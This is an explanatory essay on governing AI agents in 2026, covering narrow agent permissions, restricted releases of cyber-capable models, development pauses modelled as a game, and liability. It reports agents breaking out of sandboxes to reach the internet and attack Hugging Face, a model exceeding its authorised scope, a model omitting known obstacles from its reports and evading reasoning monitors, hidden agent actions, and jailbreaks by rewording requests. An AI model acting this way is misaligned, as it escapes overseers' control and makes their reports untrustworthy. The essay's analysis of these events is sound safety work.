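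Such an agent could not empty her inbox, but it could still do some harm. It could recommend deleting an important message, and Yue might approve the whole list without reading it. It could draft a reply promising something she didn't want to promise. A stranger could use prompt injection to make it quote her private correspondence in a reply, and would receive it if she sent the draft unread. If the agent could also browse the web, it might leak the correspondence without her sending anything.

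She would lose fairly little time by restricting the agent. Suppose the inbox holds 2,000 messages and she needs three seconds to judge each one. Sorting it herself takes 100 minutes. If the agent picks out 200 messages to delete, checking them takes 10 minutes, so the restricted agent still saves her 90% of the time. An agent with full powers would save her only 10 more minutes. She could get most of those back by letting the restricted agent move messages to a folder that empties automatically after 30 days.

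| What the agent may do | Worst direct damage to the inbox | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read and draft | None | Check the list, delete, send |
| Also move messages to a 30-day folder | An important message goes unseen, then disappears if nobody looks | Glance through the folder once a month, send |
| Also delete permanently | Any message can be lost for good | Send |

An agent can exceed its permissions if the software that enforces them has flaws. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it by exploiting flaws in a service that OpenAI had let them use. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent barriers, so that if an agent gets through one, the next still contains it. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access in each test, whereas previously they allowed it by default.

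Narrow permissions also take more staff time when the agent's assigned task is itself dangerous, as with the agent that repairs a shop's payment program. An engineer may need an hour, rather than three seconds, to check a repair.

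## Limits on who may use the strongest agents, 2026

Narrow permissions protect an honest user from an agent that goes too far, but they don't stop criminals, who can give an agent whatever access they have stolen. So in 2026 the largest developers, and for a few weeks the US government, also limited who could use the strongest agents. In a restricted release, a developer gives a model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to users that it or a government has approved. A bank can then have an agent find the flaws in its software while attackers have only a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the richest developers would have this kind of head start and could use it to prepare everyone else.

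### Project Glasswing

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners that received it, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use for partners to look for more.

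According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the best tools to defend themselves. But it wrote that releasing such a model to everyone would require safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either.

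A week later Anthropic released one to everyone, saying that its safeguards were now robust enough.

### One model in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, are the same model with different safeguards. Anybody could use Fable, while Mythos went to the Glasswing partners. Fable's filters are separate AI systems called classifiers. If a request concerns hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user is told of the switch. Another classifier looks for distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers.

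Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5 for approved defenders. It also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cyber ones. This applies the principle of least privilege to people, since each customer gets only the dangerous abilities their work requires.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable's safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. The UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such trick, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them. It keeps records of customers' use for 30 days for this purpose.

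Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average doesn't show which users were affected. If one session in 25 belonged to a security engineer and the classifiers interrupted all of those, the average would be only 4%, yet the engineers could hardly use the model for their work. The substitute, Opus 4.8, is also much weaker. It scored 5.56 on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 10.75 for Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

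Defenders have good reasons to make requests that resemble an attacker's. They often can't tell how urgent a flaw is until they show that it can be exploited, and penetration testers break into clients' systems with permission. When OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests of this kind, its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. Approved defenders can join a tier called Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model, but it still completed only 2.0% because OpenAI had also trained it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), only customers approved for a higher tier, Daybreak Red, can use this version.

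Blue may still help with more routine work, such as reviewing code or analysing malicious programs. But some security researchers complain that its limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who run open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by making the filters more accurate. In early tests of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, the filters blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than in Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the cyber requests blocked by Fable 5.1 posed little danger. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking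 behavior*, 2026).

### How users are approved

OpenAI began with individuals. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme launched in February with automatic identity checks, and in April the company started expanding it to thousands of defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Daybreak also requires legal declarations and, for individual accounts, a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in.

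Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. An approved organisation may give access only to its own security staff, must track how they use it, and can't share or resell it.

Anthropic accepts applications through two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Claude Enterprise customers outside these programmes can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks their repair. This gives many more companies the agent's findings without giving them full use of it. An attacker with such an account might still be able to scan open-source code that other companies run.

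### The American orders of June

In early June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could choose to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to deny both new models to foreign nationals. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably comply and switched the models off for everyone, according to The New Indian Express.

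The order was partly a response to a report that someone could bypass the models' safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations, while Fable stayed offline. Fable is the version with more safeguards, so officials may have trusted a short list of customers more than they trusted filters. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports.

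Neither restriction lasted long. Fable returned around the beginning of July, after Anthropic added safeguards, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public the following week. Mythos 5 remained limited to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Cyprus Mail.

### Access in December 2026

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Selected organisations received it first. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers access within days to a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. On 5 November the company began offering GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to some Daybreak Red customers. It planned to include all approved Red customers within weeks and to spend $1 billion subsidising access for public agencies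 and essential services, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, shortly after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Only some of Fairwind's more than 650 partners received Argon at first, according to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*. Google opened it to paying customers worldwide two weeks later, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

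| Model | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public, with cyber and biology safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved security teams and life scientists; Claude Enterprise customers through Claude Security |
| GPT-6 Astra | Paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers, with cyber safeguards |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red customers, in stages |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Paying developers, businesses and subscribers |
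| Gemini for cyber | Some Fairwind partners |

All three companies now sell their strongest general model widely and reserve a version with fewer cyber limits, or a separate cyber model, for approved users. The lasting restriction covers only cyber abilities, so the companies still earn money from the agents' other work.

Anthropic's own tests give some idea of what other defenders miss. Among 1,829 flaws that others had already published, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and missed about 190, while Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3% and missed about 342. The models may have read about some of these flaws in training, so the gap could be different for unknown ones.

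### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model helps only until attackers get an equally capable one some other way, most obviously by downloading it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January; its previous estimate was three months. These figures combine many kinds of test. For cyber abilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October, and AISI estimates four to seven months.

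Suppose defenders have between four and seven months from the day they receive a model. They must find their flaws, confirm and repair them, and get customers to install the repairs. Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found about 10,000 serious flaws, or 200 each. If a partner finds its 200 flaws in two weeks, repairs r of them a week, and has customers who take four weeks to install each repair, the whole job takes

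2 + 200/r + 4 weeks

The table shows how much of the work is finished when attackers catch up after four months (17 weeks) or seven (30 weeks). The times and repair rates are illustrative.

| Repairs a week | Time needed for all 200 | Installed after 4 months | Installed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 weeks | 55 | 120 |
| 10 | 26 weeks | 110 | 200 |
| 20 | 16 weeks | 200 | 200 |

At ten repairs a week, a partner with a four-month head start could fix just over half the flaws, and one with a seven-month head start could fix them all. A sensible partner would fix the worst flaws first and so remove more than half the danger in four months, but an attacker may need only one of the 90 flaws left.

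A model that found every flaw instantly would save this partner only two weeks out of 26, while repairing flaws twice as fast would save ten. This is Amdahl's law again, and it fits Anthropic's report that confirming, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Many partners now also use Mythos to write repairs. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and prepared repairs for 948 of them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. That is cheap if all 948 were serious, but volunteers and companies still have to check that such repairs don't break anything.

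The head start also matters after a repair is ready, because publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos could turn a published flaw in Windows into a working attack in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If customers take four weeks to install a repair, an attacker with such a model can attack them for nearly all of that time. Repairs are therefore safer to publish before attackers have an equal model.

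These calculations assume that open-weight developers keep pace. Defenders would have more time if those developers fell behind or stopped publishing their weights, and less or none if they learned to copy closed models more effectively or if someone stole a closed model's weights. Anthropic says its current defenses against distillation cut the data that copiers collected by 90% to 99%, which would lengthen the lag if open-weight developers depend on such copying.

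The calculations also assume that safeguards hold once the public version is on sale. Argon's restricted phase lasted two weeks and GPT-5.6's lasted less than two, both far shorter than most partners in the table would need. Mythos-level abilities stayed restricted for two months before Fable appeared. After that, anyone who could get past the filters could use those abilities without waiting for an open-weight model.

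Defenders also have to search for faults again with each new model. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that every round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler faults in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1 had. Attackers with an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5.2 will be able to look for the same faults.

Some critics think restriction is pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Neither was among the strongest models by then, and Uren thinks the hacker could do the same with an open-weight model. The two models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker got what he wanted by rewording the request and claiming to have permission. Uren concludes that governments should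 improve computer security, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

Uren is right that restricting the newest models does little about ordinary break-ins. Nearly all the attacks described earlier also used weaker models. But restriction can give defenders time to improve security. Uren also observes that nobody can tell a criminal's request from a defender's without knowing who is asking and why, which is a reason to check users, as these programmes do, instead of relying on filters alone.

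### Governments choosing customers

OpenAI complied with the government's request in June but objected to it. According to TechCentral, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with no law, process or oversight. A government that selects customers privately can favour its friends or punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court, after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

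Leaving the choice to developers is also a problem, because they profit from releasing their models and may not know about threats that intelligence agencies do. A law that set out criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would address most of Trahan's complaint while keeping the review. In June the executive order supplied only the deadline, and the export-control order didn't depend on it.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

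Restricting access to a model also limits how many people can test its developer's claims about it. Xataka (2026) argues that companies are asking for more trust while making it harder for outsiders to verify anything, and that nobody outside can audit how they choose their users. Google published no criteria for choosing users when it restricted an earlier cyber model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

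Outsiders can check some of the claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified them as serious. AISI, METR and another outside organisation tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Refusals are harder to check. A defender whom a company turns down can't tell whether the reason was a security concern, a small budget or a mistake. Publishing the criteria and the number of applications refused would help and would reveal little of use to attackers.

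### Commercial advantage

Developers gain commercially from some of these limits. A classifier that prevents distillation keeps dangerous abilities from spreading without safeguards, but it also protects the developer from cheaper competitors. Xataka makes this point about restricted access in general. Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a rival to it. Users were notified when the other safeguards were active, but not when this one was.

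Anthropic can argue that slowing the development of rival models is a safety measure, and it gave the same reason for limiting some of Fable 5.2's own improvements in AI research. But customers can't judge a limit they can't see, and a limit that hinders competitors needs more outside scrutiny than one that hinders hackers. The developers have been widening access and cutting prices, which counts somewhat in their favour. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens in April, and Mythos 5.2 costs $40.

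### Stolen and resold access

Each approved organisation could also leak its access. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200 (1 − 0.99^200). An unauthorised group gained access to one of Anthropic's restricted models within days of its launch, according to a headline carried by VKTR. Guillemet, a critic quoted by Cyber Daily, says that attackers have had equivalent abilities for months. If so, leaked access would add little to what they can already do.

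A stolen account does less lasting harm than stolen weights because the developer can close it, so these programmes rely heavily on records of use, hardware keys and approved networks. A short list of users was workable for the first 50 partners. It can't be the main protection if hundreds of thousands of defenders need access, as Anthropic expects, because some of them will certainly lose control of their accounts. The developer then has to notice misuse quickly, which can be difficult even for a developer watching its own tests. Anthropic took three months to discover its own agents' break-ins.

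### Defenders outside the United States

The June order treated every foreigner as a possible attacker. It came ten days after Anthropic announced new Glasswing partners in more than 15 countries. OpenAI likewise restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations based in the United States, although their employees abroad could use it. Many of the known victims of AI-assisted attacks were outside the country, including the governments of Taiwan, Mexico and Tajikistan.

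Foreigners benefit when an American company repairs widely used software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a Tajik ministry gets the fix too once it installs the update. But the ministry's document system may be software that no American company uses or has reason to examine. Anthropic currently requires vetting for access to Mythos 5.2, and Fairwind lists governments among the defenders it wants to help. A ministry outside the United States can therefore ask for access, but it depends on a foreign company's approval and, as events in June showed, on the American government's continued consent.

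## Pauses in development and the pressure to continue, 2026

Limits on who may use an agent don't prevent accidents before its release, and the worst break-ins of July 2026 happened during tests. A developer can only be sure of preventing such accidents if it stops training and testing its strongest agents. The economic argument that Gwern and others made implies that no company will stop for long, because a rival that continues will take its customers.

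### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers each decide whether to pause or continue. The table gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second pauses | Second continues |
|---|---|---|
| First pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival pauses, a developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If its rival continues, the developer gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. In this prisoner's dilemma, continuing is worth 1 more in both cases, so both developers continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

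Now suppose that whoever continues has to pay a liability of x. Continuing then pays 4 − x or 2 − x, and pausing is better whatever the rival does when

4 − x < 3 and 2 − x < 1

Both conditions hold when x is above 1. With a liability of 1.5, a developer that continues gets 2.5 or 0.5, so both developers pause, get 3 each and never have to pay the liability. If a developer that continues has only a 10% chance of having to pay, the liability must be above 10 to have the same effect.

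The result depends on the payoffs. If a race between two developers would probably cause a disaster that ruined both, continuing together might be worth 0 instead of 2, and a developer whose rival continued would do better to pause. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about this payoff. A developer may also pause alone if its agents start damaging its own systems, because it bears that damage itself, as it would if it were liable for it. Once it has repaired the fault, it has the same reason to continue as before. Harm to other people affects its choice only if it cares about them or expects to pay for the harm.

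### What stopped, and for how long

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game, a developer that promises to pause whatever happens gives its rival a payoff of 4. A developer with a long lead can pause and still be ahead afterwards, so the new condition limits how much ground Anthropic can lose by pausing. But developers are under most pressure to cut corners when competition is close, and that is when the new policy no longer requires a pause, as predicted.

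In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let the runs restart one by one under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on customers' products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

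Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents discovered unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

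OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, had published a review of OpenAI's internal safeguards from earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

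On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| What stopped | For how long | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, tests, customers' products |
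| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Release of Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI's training, tests and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days | Security tests by teams of agents |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Cancelling a finished model is a bigger sacrifice than delaying a training run. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it had a better model on the market seven weeks after the report. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, the test of office work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days earlier, and Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying customers in October.

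The pauses clearly improved security, but there is less evidence that they improved the agents' behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, and thezvi doubts that OpenAI's extra precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

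The pressure to continue also affects OpenAI's new safeguards. Its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a rival that skipped it could run about 20% more agents on the same hardware. If an alert suggests an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Frequent false alarms would slow research further and give managers a reason to loosen the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its main safety document. The new version may well be stricter, but Anthropic's pledge shows that a developer can weaken its own rules.

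### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each developer, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to ANI, Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for joint restraint.

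Giving evaluators access slows a developer only a little. Coordinating the pace of development with other developers would slow it much more, and neither company promised to slow down on its own. But evaluators could make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, because developers choose whether to slow down each time they build a new model.

Suppose each developer pauses as long as the other does, and continues for good once it sees that the other has continued. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round, by getting 4 instead of 3. In every later round it loses 1, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now, the later losses add up to

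δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

This exceeds the gain of 1 when δ is above 0.5, so developers that care enough about the future will keep the agreement. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheater gains in both, and δ² must be above 0.5, so δ must be above about 0.71. The agreement becomes harder to sustain the longer cheating stays hidden. OpenAI resumed training three weeks before announcing it. If another developer had been holding back in return, it might have spent those three weeks doing so for nothing, whereas an evaluator inside OpenAI could have alerted it immediately.

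Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. Such delays can work when releasing a faulty product would hurt the developer itself. They are less effective against harm to others, or against risks that a developer notices but fears its rivals will ignore.

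President Trump more firmly opposed slowing down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promising never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The argument from national advantage is strongest against a long pause by one country. If the developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, kept their pace, an 11-day pause by every American developer would use up about a tenth of the four-month lead that Epoch AI found, and a four-month pause would use up all of it. The loss would be smaller if the trailing developers depend on copying the leaders, because they would have less to copy.

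Delay also has drawbacks unrelated to rivalry. About five million people die worldwide each month. If AI eventually halved death rates, as in one of Jones's examples, reaching that point a month later would mean about 2.5 million more deaths, or 0.03% of the world's population. Counting only the lives of people now alive, a month's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.03 percentage points. Sytsma's estimate implies that getting self-multiplying agents a month later would cost the United States about $0.9 trillion in income, after subtracting growth that would have happened anyway. Both figures assume that a month's pause delays the benefits by a whole month. A short pause by one company would delay them much less, because its competitors would carry on.

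### What could make continuing more expensive

California has gone furthest towards imposing liability. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what he called "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

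California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the 2025 rate, which would not change any developer's decision. But a court could instead count a misleading statement once for each user who saw it, and with a million users the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. An order to use them would make OpenAI continue more carefully, which is not one of the two choices in the game.

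OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major developer has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the game, if only one developer faces a liability above 1, it pauses and gets 1 while its rival continues and gets 4, so the liability has to fall on any developer that continues. But courts decide cases one at a time, and other developers would also learn from a judgment against OpenAI what to expect.

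Other measures had not gone as far:

- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. An inquiry can lead to a case, but it doesn't impose a penalty by itself.
- Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. The Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it is less clear that a fine could follow from tests of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.
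- Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. An audit costs a developer little compared with a pause, but it can raise the chance that somebody discovers unsafe work, and so the expected cost of any penalty.
- On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation and the president's displeasure.
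- The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. These may build trust, but neither limits what a developer may train.

### Why liability is hard to assign

A court needs to know who was at fault for an agent's action. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents with employees, brokers and others who act on someone else's behalf. The person who delegates the work usually knows less about it than the agent does and can't foresee every decision the agent will have to make. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It isn't clear which sites the agent may use, when it should ask for permission, whether it may pass work to other agents, or who is liable if it breaks the law.

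Employers usually deal with this problem by rewarding good work, monitoring employees and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on AI agents. A share of the profits gives an employee a reason to raise them, but a bonus won't motivate an agent unless its training makes it act as if money mattered. A supervisor may not understand why an agent made a decision, or may be unable to keep up with thousands of decisions an hour. An agent may also repeat a harmful action many times before a court can act.

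*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with the even more basic difficulty of finding out which AI acted. In its imagined case, a householder lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and uses several agents based on a cheap open-weight model. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The householder's agent and the other company's model both report that they followed the householder's instructions, the open-weight agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved one of the new connections.

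According to Arbel and colleagues, the law must connect each action to a person who could have prevented it, and it must also tell the agents apart if it is to influence them directly. The first task was fairly easy in the Hugging Face case once OpenAI checked its records, because the roughly 700 agents in the attack were all its own. The attack might have gone untraced if the agents had run on downloaded weights and rented computers.

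To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property and make contracts, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate that identifies the company. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so they would avoid breaking the law if doing so cost the company its assets.

This would work best for agents with lasting goals and a lot to lose. A company with $10,000 in assets can't pay for $10 million of damage, so its owners might take risks they would avoid if they had to pay in full. The proposal would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but that brings back the question of what they could have foreseen.

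The largest developers also have limited assets. If continuing carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability therefore deters large disasters less than it should, and no one could enforce it after a disaster that nobody survived. Rules that apply before the harm happens, such as compulsory safeguards, audits and insurance, are more useful for such risks.

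### Whether the prediction held

The pauses refute the claim that developers will keep building agents whatever the risk. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models and then gave up a finished one, even though its competitors kept releasing theirs. If the game's payoffs had applied to OpenAI all summer, it would have continued.

OpenAI most likely paused because continuing had begun to harm its own interests. Its agents had taken over one of its research clusters and attacked a company it did business with, and regulators were paying attention. It resumed once it had repaired the flaws it found. OpenAI may also have acted out of concern for other people, but the pauses were too short to show how much it would sacrifice for them.

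The events of 2026 supported a more modest prediction, that competition keeps pushing developers towards more capable agents even when fear slows them down. OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, its next agent was stronger and cheaper, and Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge before the worst incidents. The prediction would face a harder test if a developer had to keep its best agent off the market for many months, for the sake of people who are not its customers, while a rival sold one just as good.
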